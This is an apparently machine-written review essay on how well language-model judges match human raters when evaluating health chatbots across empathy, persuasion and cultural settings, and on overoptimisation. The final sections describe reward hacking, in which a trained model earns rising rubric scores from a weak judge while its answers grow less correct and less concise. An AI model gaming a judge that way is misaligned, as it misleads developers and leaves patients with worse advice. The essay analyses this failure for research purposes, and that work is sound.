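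The raters scored both models above both human comments for effectiveness, clarity, support and fit to the person's situation. They scored GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on nearly everything except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. They ranked the two models about equally for overall quality. When they imagined the person following the advice for months, they favored GPT-4o, but the difference was not statistically significant.

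A second experiment with 49 raters found a clearer shift. A language model had edited the best human comments and GPT-4o's replies, either with or without suggestions from the first raters. The new raters ranked the human comments edited without suggestions highest for overall quality, and GPT-4o's replies edited without suggestions highest for long-term benefit. Length may partly explain these rankings. Editing without suggestions lengthened the human comments from an average of 113 words to 317. Editing with suggestions left them at about 120 words, and raters ranked these shorter versions last on both questions.

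These results make it harder to say what a judge of emotional tone should predict, because raters may choose one reply as "best" and another as "best in the long run." The study did not test a model judge or ask the people who wrote the posts, and the raters' guesses about long-term benefit are not evidence that anyone benefited. In a separate survey of 148 undergraduates, most said they would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like chatbot or an ordinary commercial one than with a coach. The results of Chi and colleagues suggest that a developer who followed that preference by telling GPT-5.6 to act as a friend would also get more endorsement.

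### Predicting whether a reader will change their mind

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses records of how the actual reader reacted, which the empathy studies lacked. The records come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster marks it with a delta symbol. The researchers paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one to the same post, which gave them 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts. Eight language models, each playing the poster, then read each reply separately and decided whether it had changed their view.

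Kappa between the models and the posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half of the replies had succeeded, a model would be right half the time by chance however often it said yes. If $e$ is the share of replies it gets wrong,

$$\kappa = \frac{(1-e) - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 1 - 2e$$

GPT-5.5 misjudged 41.1% of the replies. Randomness cannot explain such poor results, because seven of the eight models gave much the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the experiment.

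The models agreed with one another more than with the posters. Even the two models that agreed least had a kappa of 0.190, slightly higher than the best model's kappa with the posters, and the pair that agreed most reached 0.548. A panel of such judges could therefore agree on a verdict that the reader doesn't share.

The models also differed in how often they judged a reply persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so for about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 for about 33%, as calculated from the published error rates. The researchers then changed the instructions so that each model predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster. All eight then judged fewer replies persuasive. Gemini's rate fell from 80% to about 20% on the same replies, while its kappa changed little (0.09 and 0.06). An absolute figure such as "80% of simulated readers were persuaded" therefore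 depends heavily on how the prompt is worded.

### What moved the posters and what moved the models

Another model, GPT-5.1, labelled each reply by whether it appealed to reason, emotion or credibility, which includes personal experience and expert sources. A reply could have more than one label.

| The reply appealed to | Share of replies | Posters persuaded | Judged persuasive by models (average) |
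|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion alone | 1.0% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Credibility alone | 0.2% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Emotion and credibility | about 1.5% | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| Reason, emotion and credibility | 15.2% | 57.1% | 65.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credibility. The gap for purely emotional replies is 17 percentage points, but it is based on about 60 replies, of which 25 succeeded. With so few replies, the posters' underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 54%. The models' average is still below that range, so some gap probably exists.

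The second and third rows suggest that credibility sways models more when it accompanies emotion. Replies that relied on credibility alone persuaded models and posters about equally rarely, though there were only about 13 of them. Replies that combined emotion with credibility persuaded models twice as often as purely emotional ones did, but persuaded posters hardly more often. In health, this could mean that a judge undervalues a mother's account of a frightening night in hospital until she mentions that she is a nurse.

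Replies that combined all three appeals persuaded the models more often than they persuaded the posters, so it does not follow that models ignore emotion in general. Most health messages, such as vaccine leaflets, mix facts with feeling.

The results on differences in wording are based on far more data, because the researchers could use every reply. They estimated how each feature changed the odds that a reply would succeed, with the other measured features held constant. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with success.

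| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Contains links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Uses different vocabulary from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Uses "we" and "our" | 1.03 (no clear effect) | 0.90 |
| Uses definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |

Posters and models both favoured long replies with links. They differed on novelty, which the researchers measured by how few words the reply shared with the post. Posters were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the post's wording. Kumar and colleagues' instructions to their model judge follow common advice on empathy and recommend mirroring the other person's words to show that one has listened. Mirroring may well make someone feel heard, but a judge that rewards repetition could mark down a reply for including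 the unfamiliar fact that would have changed the person's mind.

The models also penalised inclusive wording, which had no clear effect on Reddit posters. Public health campaigns use such wording when they ask people to protect "our" community, so a team that chooses slogans by a model's score might drop a harmless phrase. The penalty is small, though, and may not carry over from Reddit arguments to slogans.

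### From Reddit debates to health advice

People who post on ChangeMyView have asked strangers to prove them wrong. Emotion may matter more, or in a different way, to the decision of a parent who can't sleep before a vaccination and hasn't asked for a debate. Chen and colleagues note that Reddit's users tend to be young, English-speaking and politically engaged. They found no consistent difference in agreement between posts about facts, values and policies, which modestly suggests that the problem isn't confined to one kind of question, but they did not analyse health posts separately.

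The delta is also a crude measure because it treats a small concession and a complete reversal alike. It could count a poster as unpersuaded if a reply persuaded them only after further discussion. A yes-or-no label might miss the progress of a parent who goes from refusing a vaccine to agreeing to talk with a nurse.

The emotional labels are uncertain too. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand. Their kappa with each other was 0.66, and GPT-5.1's was 0.57 with one and 0.74 with the other. Overall agreement was reasonable, but a random sample of 100 would contain about one purely emotional reply, so the check provides almost no evidence about the labels in that category, which has the widest gap.

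A stronger objection in defense of model judges is that the study has no human benchmark, since nobody asked other people to predict which replies would earn a delta. Strangers might have done little better than GPT-5.5, because the outcome depends on the poster's history, mood and values, and the post was the models' only source of information about these. The models' agreement with one another suggests that they share some mistaken assumptions about persuasion, but it doesn't establish how much of the error a well-informed person would have avoided.

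This lack of a benchmark matters less to a health developer than to a theory of how models reason, because a judge's score does not become more useful for predicting who will change their mind just because nobody can predict this from the text alone. Recognition is the only ability with good support, so a developer can reasonably use a judge to find answers that ignore an obvious fear or agree too readily with a user's account, while people check for dismissive ones. None of these studies compared a judge's score directly with the feelings of the person who received the reply, so they have not shown that the score can estimate how a patient will feel. Models have been tested directly on predicting who will change their mind, and the best of eight beat chance by about nine percentage points.

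## Whether judges recognise advice that fits a culture and a language

How a reader takes health advice also depends on where she lives, what she can afford and who else in her household has a say. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) interviewed five Indian health organisations about what makes a chatbot's answer good or bad. One organisation described a woman whose family opposes her plan to take up new training. It did not want a chatbot to tell her that this is her individual freedom and that she should just avoid her family. Many women can't avoid the people they live with, though the advice might suit a reader who lives alone.

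A model judge might still approve the answer for any of three reasons. The rubric could be wrong for the place, for instance if it awards points for encouraging independence. The judge could be weak in the language, and so misread an answer in Malayalam or miss that the wording is rude. Or the judge could lack knowledge of local norms, and so fail to recognise that the answer would offend the woman's family, even if it interprets every word correctly and its rubric covers respect for them.

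To find out which of these causes lowers agreement between a judge and local people, a researcher has to change one thing at a time. If a locally written rubric removes the disagreement, the old rubric caused it. If translating the answers into English removes it, the judge handled the original language poorly. Disagreement that remains after both changes probably comes from local norms the judge doesn't recognise. None of the four studies below made all these comparisons, but each provides some evidence about at least one cause.

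### A rubric written for another country

The clearest examples of a wrong rubric come from Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot built by the Myna Mahila Foundation, a Mumbai non-profit. It gives women in an underserved community information about sexual and reproductive health. Dey, S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, tested it on HealthBench, whose grader adds up the weights of criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. They found 637 HealthBench conversations about sexual and reproductive health and used the 330 with a single message. Myna Bolo answered 244 of them. It declined the other 86, mostly because they mentioned places outside its knowledge base, such as Egypt or Germany, or needed expert knowledge.

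The grader consistently gave the 244 answers low scores, although local healthcare providers had rated several of them highly. Two reviewers, both native Hindi speakers, read the answers alongside the criteria to find out why. One had a background in public health and the other had training in sexual and reproductive health.

One HealthBench user asks whether she can breastfeed in public and what the laws are. Myna Bolo told her that India has no specific law against it, that people generally accept it, and that she could use a shawl or dupatta (a long scarf) if she felt shy. It missed a criterion that required the answer to mention that, at least in the US, the law protects breastfeeding in public, which is no use to a woman in Mumbai. The question doesn't say where the user lives, so whoever wrote the criterion had to assume a location, and it was the wrong one for everyone Myna Bolo serves.

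A criterion like this limits the score of even a perfect local answer, because its points stay in the denominator. Suppose a rubric has 30 positive points, 8 of them for describing American law. An answer that meets every other criterion gets 22/30, or 0.73, and the chatbot can earn the other 8 points only by describing American law to women in Mumbai. The same problem affected a question about the cost of an IUD. Myna Bolo said that government hospitals fit one free and that a copper device costs about 150 to 300 rupees at a medical store. The criterion awarded points for explaining insurance cover and giving a price of up to $1,300 without it.

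The fish case is less convincing. Asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo recommended well-cooked, low-mercury fish that people in India can buy, including rohu, katla and pomfret. The criterion required a list of high-mercury fish to avoid, such as shark, swordfish, king mackerel and bigeye tuna. Dey and colleagues object that these are largely examples from the US market. (In one place they describe the criterion as a list of safe fish, which doesn't match the wording in their appendix.) The answer did cover what the user asked, but mercury is just as harmful in India, and if her local fishmonger sells shark, she needs to know to avoid it. A good Indian rubric would keep the criterion but name high-mercury fish sold in India.

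The grader may be at fault in the case of the late period. A user wrote that her period was almost two weeks late and asked whether to worry. Myna Bolo listed stress, weight changes, diet, exercise and pregnancy as possible causes, and told her to think about taking a pregnancy test "if there's a chance". The criterion required the answer to name pregnancy as a possible cause and give specific next steps, such as taking a test if she is sexually active. Myna Bolo did almost exactly that, but the grader gave it no credit because it did not explicitly mention sexual activity.

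Dey and colleagues blame HealthBench's requirement for explicit wording. They point out that "if there's a chance" respects the user's privacy in a place where sex before marriage is taboo. However, the words "such as" in the criterion allow a politer phrase. A grader that took the taboo into account could have accepted the answer under the existing rubric, so this looks more like a failure to recognise local norms than a fault in the rubric. The politeness also makes the answer less clear. Pregnancy comes last on the list, and the answer ends by telling the user not to worry too much. A teenager with little sex education might not understand what "a chance" refers to, and neither the grader's judgment nor the reviewers' shows whether she would.

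Some of the mismatches come from ambiguous wording rather than culture. One user wrote "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" The rubric's author took 48 to be the woman's age, while the chatbot, Myna Bolo, took it to mean 48 hours of bleeding. The chatbot's reading was sensible for a service aimed at women before menopause, but a person would probably have asked which she meant.

### When the rubric may have been right

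Dey and colleagues also count a case of possible postpartum depression among the rubric's failures. A 28-year-old who gave birth two weeks ago writes that she feels depressed, cries every day and can't sleep well. She doesn't know how to find therapy or whether she can see a doctor. She asks for medicines, perhaps herbal ones, and home remedies.

Myna Bolo told her it is normal to feel this way after having a baby. It suggested talking to a relative or friend, drinking warm turmeric milk or chamomile tea, and trying meditation and breathing exercises. It also said she should see a doctor or therapist if the feelings didn't go away. The HealthBench criterion was that the answer should give examples of prescription medicines, such as the antidepressant sertraline.

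Dey and colleagues defend the chatbot by saying that these medicines are not available in India, at least without a prescription, and that a chatbot shouldn't suggest one without a consultation. This concern is reasonable. Indian community members wrote in one of their questions for Hamna and colleagues that villagers often get medicines from a pharmacy without a doctor's advice, so a woman who reads the name of an antidepressant might try to buy it.

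But if a medicine needs a prescription, that is a reason to send her to a doctor. She had said she didn't know whether she could see one, and learning that doctors have effective treatments for her condition might persuade her to try. Low mood in the first days after a birth is common and usually passes within about two weeks, but hers has already lasted that long. A clinician would want to check for depression at this point and ask whether she has thought of harming herself or the baby. Myna Bolo did neither, and it made professional help the last resort.

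The answer also departed from the chatbot's design. According to Dey and colleagues, Myna Bolo is supposed to direct users straight to a healthcare provider in such cases. A better rubric for India might not require the name of a drug, but it should still penalise this answer. If the developers had attributed every low score to Western bias, they would have missed a potentially dangerous fault.

That risk is greater because both people who reviewed the answers were co-authors of the paper, and three of its seven authors belong to the foundation that built Myna Bolo. The women who use Myna Bolo did not rate the answers. The paper doesn't report the chatbot's average score or how many of the lost points came from criteria that were wrong for India. The seven published cases are good evidence that HealthBench contains criteria that don't suit Mumbai, but they don't show how much of the low score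 those criteria explain.

Language probably does not explain these results, because the study used English answers to mostly English questions. Myna Bolo can also reply in Hindi, Marathi and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), and a grader might have had more trouble with those replies.

### From English to Kinyarwanda

The best evidence on language comes from Rwanda. Community health workers with limited training provide much of the frontline care in poorer countries, often in languages other than English and with few tests or drugs. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* argues that medical exams don't reflect these conditions, so high exam marks are weak evidence that a model can help there.

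In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians and five model judges use 11 criteria to score answers to questions from Rwandan health workers. The best model judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient and GPT-5 too harsh.

The researchers tried panels that combined lenient and harsh judges to balance the models' biases, but agreement improved on only one more criterion. A panel can offset one judge's leniency with another's harshness, but it can't remove the shared mistakes described earlier. If both judges wrongly mark an answer down because it sends the patient to a village health post rather than a hospital, their average score will also be too low. The Rwandan results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it.

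An earlier preprint of the study, *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that the judges' performance and cost-effectiveness fell substantially when the inputs changed from English to Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. This comparison comes closest to the test of changing one thing at a time, and is good evidence that the judges' weakness in Kinyarwanda matters. But language can't be the only problem, because even the best judge failed to match the clinicians on most criteria with English inputs.

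A judge can be less cost-effective in a less common language because it may cost more to run and be right less often. Companies usually charge for a model by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and models tend to split words from less common languages into more tokens. In an invented example, a judge costs one cent per answer in English and gets 80% of its verdicts right, while in Kinyarwanda it costs two cents and gets 60% right. The cost of each correct verdict rises from 1/0.8 = 1.25 cents to 2/0.6 = 3.33 cents, nearly three times as much. That may still be far cheaper than a clinician, but the verdicts are less useful because more of them are wrong.

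Translating the answers into English before judging them would avoid some of this, but the translation could remove faults that a Rwandan reader would notice. A clumsy or insulting sentence in Kinyarwanda may become fluent, polite English.

The study compared the judges with six clinicians; the community health workers who had asked the questions didn't rate the answers. The preprint describes the clinicians' ratings as highly inconsistent and suggests that the field may need to rethink what counts as a correct answer. A judge can hardly agree closely with six people who disagree among themselves, so the clinicians' inconsistency may explain part of the shortfall, but it doesn't easily explain why one model was too lenient overall and another too harsh.

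### Two judges and 23 Indian raters

Hamna and colleagues asked members of the public instead. They built Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, with advice from the five health organisations. Fifteen paid workers, all native speakers, wrote 810 questions that drew on their own lives. One worker asked whether papaya leaves help with dengue. Another wrote that the older women at home want babies breastfed straight after birth but hospital doctors prevent it, and asked what to do.

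Three language models answered the questions: Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Sarvam-M, which an Indian company developed with Indian languages in mind. Then 23 workers, including 12 of the question writers, rated each answer yes, somewhat or no for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M judged the answers on the same four qualities.

The judges' scores correlated at about 0.13 with the human raters' scores and at about 0.40 with each other. Both judges gave nearly everything close to full marks, and the spread of their scores was about 6% of the average, compared with 27% for the human raters. The human raters were stricter about missing information, subtle errors and poor use of the language.

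When choosing between two answers, the human raters favoured Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o favoured Sarvam-M. A developer who relied on GPT-4o to pick a model would therefore have passed over the one people preferred. The human raters and model judges all ranked Llama last, so the judges were still useful for ruling out the weakest model. According to the paper's main text, Sarvam-M preferred Qwen3's answers to its own, which would count against self-preference. But according to a chart caption in the same paper, the model judges favoured Sarvam-M.

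A correlation of 0.13 looks terrible, but the human raters may not have agreed with one another either, and that would limit how well any judge could do. Random disagreement lowers a correlation according to

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_H R_J}$$

where $R_H$ is the reliability of the human scores, meaning how well they would correlate with scores from a fresh set of similar raters, and $R_J$ is the same for the judges. The two judges' correlation of 0.40 gives a rough value for $R_J$. Hamna and colleagues don't report how far the human raters agreed, so $R_H$ is unknown. If it was as low as 0.3, the highest possible correlation would be $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.4}$, or about 0.35. That is a low ceiling, but the judges are still well below it. For random disagreement to explain the whole shortfall, $R_H$ would have to be about 0.04, which would mean that the human scores were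 almost pure noise.

I doubt they were that bad, but the comparison has other weaknesses. When choosing between two answers, the human raters followed their personal preference and had no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The judges had instructions to weigh clarity, helpfulness, accuracy, completeness and safety, which may explain some of the difference between the models they preferred and the ones the raters preferred. The raters also said that they found accuracy hard to assess, so a judge that disagreed with them about accuracy might have been right.

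The scores also don't isolate cultural fit, because none of the four criteria covers it directly. The health organisations had stressed sensitivity to family and social setting, and wanted chatbots to ask for missing details before answering. Hamna and colleagues condensed this advice into four general criteria that non-experts could apply to a single reply. A rater could mark an answer as unhelpful because it ignored her family, but a low score could equally reflect bad grammar. The study therefore shows that these judges were poor substitutes for these raters in three Indian languages, but not whether language or norms caused the disagreement. Sarvam-M's results hint that a judge built for Indian languages can still disagree with Indian readers.

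It is also unclear how well the raters represent the people a public health chatbot would serve. The 15 question writers were between 19 and 36, all but one had studied beyond high school, and everyone in the group used chatbots regularly. One organisation found in its own tests that community health workers preferred concise answers, while patients and caregivers wanted longer, more reassuring ones. Dey and colleagues, however, report from their research in Mumbai that patients with limited literacy preferred brief next steps and clear warning signs. A rubric with a single rule about length would be wrong for one of these groups, even though all of them live in India.

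### The same rubric in five African communities

Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, come closest to isolating local norms, because their judges and human raters used the same scale and mostly read English. They had language models write 199 four-paragraph stories about managing diabetes in everyday life, with a picture for each paragraph. Each story featured someone from one of five communities: the Kikuyu and the Luo of Kenya, the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana of Mozambique. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese and the rest in English, the languages these communities commonly use for formal writing.

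Nineteen people from the five communities scored the stories for cultural fit from 0 to 100. A score of 21 to 40 meant a story had some cultural details but used them weakly or generically, and 61 to 80 meant most of the details were meaningful and suited the community. Five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, each scored the same stories three times, and the researchers averaged each model's scores.

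| Community | Community's average score | Agreement between community raters | Judges' correlation with community | Judges' average minus community's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 65.6 | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 57.4 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 76.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 24.5 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa | 62.8 | 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

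The third column is an intraclass correlation for a single rater. The Luo and Hausa results are very good, and they show that model judges can sometimes recognise cultural fit. For the Luo stories, every judge did nearly as well as was possible given how much the raters disagreed with one another.

The same judges, with the same instructions, did badly on the AmaXhosa stories. None of their correlations was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The best was 0.40, but with 40 stories the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.63. The most likely cause is that the judges lack information about AmaXhosa life, though only two people represented the community and they may have had unusual views. Disagreement between the raters doesn't explain the result. Individual AmaXhosa raters agreed with each other as well as Luo raters did, and the reliability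 of their averaged scores was 0.77, which by the formula above would allow a correlation of up to about 0.88. The judges' grasp of English can't explain it either, since they did well on the Luo stories in English.

The raters' comments show what knowledge a judge would need. One story treated umxhentso, a traditional AmaXhosa dance, as a food. Raters from three communities objected to sadza, a Zimbabwean dish that the models had put into their stories. A Hausa rater noticed advice to boil tuwo shinkafa, a rice dish, instead of frying it, though nobody fries it. This last mistake matters most for health, because advice to give up a habit that nobody has is useless to a person with diabetes and could make her doubt the rest of the advice.

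The Xichangana results are worse in a different way, because all five judges scored the stories in the 60s on average, while the community's raters gave them 24.5. A developer who released everything that scored above 60 would have approved stories that the community thought barely reflected its life. Favouritism towards related models can't fully explain the gap. Four of the judges were newer relatives of models that had written some of the stories, but the fifth, Kimi, had no relative among the writers and still scored the stories 38 points too high.

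Both language and norms may have contributed here. One Mozambican rater found the Portuguese fluent but Brazilian, because it used the gerund so often. A judge could handle Portuguese well and still miss this, since the sentences are correct in Brazil. Another rater said that nobody wears a hat to a hospital consultation, because people consider it disrespectful. Noticing that requires knowledge of manners, whatever language the story is in. Ochieng and colleagues didn't test whether the judges caught these faults, so we can't divide the 38 points between language and norms.

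The size of the gap is more informative than the judges' low correlations on these stories. The community raters agreed that the stories were bad and gave nearly all of them similarly low scores, which left little variation for a judge to track. They agreed poorly about the small differences between the stories.

A developer can't correct all this with one adjustment. Subtracting 40 points from the judges' scores would bring them close to the Xichangana raters' average, but it would make the scores for the Kikuyu stories much too low, since two of the judges already scored those about 15 points too low. It is also hard to predict where a judge will work. The judges did best in Luo, even though it has fewer speakers than either Kikuyu or Xhosa and models might therefore be expected to know less about Luo life.

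These were illustrated stories, whereas a health chatbot mostly sends text. The raters marked 26% of the picture details they selected as not connected to their community, compared with 14% of the text passages, so some of the judges' errors may come from misreading pictures. Ochieng and colleagues also didn't measure whether a well-fitting story made readers understand more, trust the advice or change what they ate. A story that the community scored highly seemed true to life there, but its advice could still be medically wrong.

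## Whether optimisation widens the gap between judge and user

Once a developer optimises a chatbot against a judge's scores, the judge's mistakes start to change what users read.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$$J = V + B + \varepsilon$$

$V$ is the answer's true value, which for a health chatbot would be its value to the user. $B$ is bias, the judge's consistent rewards or penalties for reasons that users don't share, such as a bonus for length. $\varepsilon$ is noise, which would vary if the judge scored the same answer again. The developer sees only $J$. An answer may come top because it is good, because it has features the judge favours, or because noise happened to raise its score.

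A bias can change how candidates rank, and therefore which one wins, only if it differs between them.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

In the simplest form of optimisation, called best-of-n, the chatbot writes $n$ answers to one question, the judge scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Suppose that scores and user value are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and expected value rises in a straight line with the score. Measure both in standard deviations from the average answer. If $r$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and user value, and $m_n$ is the expected highest score among $n$ candidates, then

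$$\text{expected rise in score} = m_n, \qquad \text{expected gain for users} = r\,m_n$$

With 16 candidates, $m_n$ is 1.77, so the judge's score rises by 1.77 standard deviations. The last section gave a correlation of 0.13 for the two judges and the Indian raters. At that correlation, users gain 0.13 × 1.77, or about 0.23 standard deviations.

| Candidates | Rise in judge's score | Users' gain if r = 0.13 | Users' gain if r = 0.8 |
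|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.23 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.30 | 1.87 |

The gap between the judge's score and the users' gain widens as the number of candidates grows, even with the good judge. With the poor judge, the answer chosen from 16 candidates would be better than the average candidate about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick. If value, bias and noise are unrelated, only $r^2$ of the rise in its score, or 1.7%, comes from user value, and the rest comes from bias and noise.

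Users still gain a little, as they would at any correlation above zero, so this model predicts waste rather than harm. The developer pays for 16 answers and 16 judgements, then reports an improvement that users would hardly notice. Users would be harmed only if the correlation were negative, and testing a judge only against clinicians can't always rule that out.

The calculation also assumes that the candidates are independent and that the correlation holds among answers to a single question. The correlation of 0.13 comes from three models' answers to many questions, so it could be higher or lower among 16 answers to one question. The most doubtful assumption is that the relationship is linear, because a judge that ranks ordinary answers sensibly may be much less reliable about the strange answers that get the highest scores.

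Random errors in the judge's scores should matter less in training than in best-of-n, because they mostly cancel out over many answers and so give the model little to learn from. A consistent bonus for length does not cancel out, so the model can learn to write longer answers.

### When users end up worse off

Optimisation can do harm when the qualities a judge scores compete with those it doesn't. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a system whose target includes only some of the things a person values, when limited resources force trade-offs between them. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation website reward advertising revenue and engagement quality, but leave out content diversity and community well-being, which are harder to measure. All four compete for users' attention and space on the page. As the system optimises, total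 value rises, levels off and then falls, while the target keeps rising.

A smaller version of their example applies to a health chatbot. Let $x$ be the amount of medical detail in an answer, which the judge scores, and let $y$ be how easily a worried parent can find out what to do next, which the judge doesn't score. Because the parent's attention is limited, $x^2 + y^2 = 100$. The answer's value to her is $x + y$.

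| Stage of optimisation | Detail (the judge's score) | Ease of finding the next step | Value to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Early | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Later | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first changes help the user because the original answer lacked detail, but by the end she is worse off than at the start. The judge's score rises at every stage, so it gives the developer no reason to stop optimising.

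Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every unscored quality ends at its lowest possible level. They note that this isn't necessarily bad, since the gains elsewhere may be worth more. A loss is guaranteed only if total value cannot stay high when any single quality goes to an extreme, and if the unscored qualities can fall far enough. Both conditions seem plausible for an urgent question, where accurate background can't make up for a parent missing the advice to call an ambulance. But many unscored qualities hardly compete for space. A kind opening sentence takes ten words, so optimising for a judge that ignores kindness may not remove it.

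Value can also fall because of rare, very large errors (heavy tails). Suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly, except that it misreads 1% of them and gives those a bonus larger than any real difference in quality. With 16 candidates, there is a 15% chance that at least one gets the bonus, and users gain about 1.5 standard deviations on average. With 256 candidates, the chance rises to 92% and the average gain drops to about 0.8, because the judge usually picks an answer it has misread. If the errors have no upper limit, the gain can shrink towards zero, but it won't become negative unless the judge tends to make these errors on bad answers.

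### Overoptimisation in earlier experiments

AI researchers call the fall in true value overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human preferences would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of paired answers, optimised a language model against these smaller models, and tracked how the gold standard model scored the language model's answers.

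The gold score rose and then fell while the smaller models' scores kept going up. For best-of-n, it closely followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from the original ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and beyond $\alpha/\beta$ the answers are worse than with no optimisation at all. Gao and colleagues chose it using data on up to 1,000 candidates and then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Choosing the best of 16 gives a $d$ of about 1.35, and the best of 60,000 about 3.2, so ordinary use of best-of-n remains at the mild end of this range. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve.

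Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall. With such noise, expected true value always rises with the score, as in the calculation for 16 answers. The fall must have had another cause, such as a different pattern of errors or a relationship between score and true value that no longer held at high scores.

Larger reward models and more preference data both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. This is a concern for a health team that can collect only a few hundred judgements from clinicians or patients, though the threshold may differ for newer models.

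Developers can't avoid the problem just by dropping the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that with methods such as direct preference optimisation, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers rose and fell in a similar way. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent this and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that a new formula closely fitted the results when reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (weights) learned from preferences supplied by a gold-standard model with 70 billion.

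All three studies used a model in place of people. They are good evidence that optimising against an imperfect copy of a standard eventually stops improving results by that standard, but they can't show how far developers could optimise a real chatbot before its users were worse off.

### Training against a weak and a strong judge

In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, tested this in medicine. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. The judge applying the rubrics was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and weak model, in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other. The runs were otherwise identical.

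The researchers used a panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as the reference. At regular intervals, they calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. This share of wrongly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge.

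Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria. That figure covers all of its marks, including many easy ones, whereas training acts on the marks that change. This is a serious problem for the validation studies described earlier, because almost all of them measured agreement on answers that nobody had optimised against the judge. A judge can do well in such a study and still be wrong about most of what a chatbot learns from its marks.

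Even so, the model trained with the weak judge improved on the panel's rubric score, which climbed from 0.25 to 0.38 about halfway through training, then slipped to 0.36. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.29, then slipped to 0.28, while the model trained with the strong judge reached 0.32. These results suggest that training with the weak judge was more wasteful than harmful. The weak judge's score was still rising near the end, so a developer who watched only that score would have trained past the best version.

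When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge run starting with models two and four times the size, the final scores were better, but the share of wrong credits again climbed by about 25 percentage points.

They also examined 53,447 cases, from the medical runs and two similar runs in science, where the judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that covered only some. In an invented example, a criterion might require an answer to recommend rest and say when to return to the clinic, and the judge would credit an answer that only recommended rest. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge seems to make fewer errors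 of the same kinds.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Even a perfect judge would be a poor guide if the rubric left out what matters. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model's answers with those of the version trained by the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

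The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The researchers repeated the exercise with HealthBench conversations, which the model had not seen in training.

| Panel's rating without a rubric | Scale AI's prompts, before | After | HealthBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
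| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
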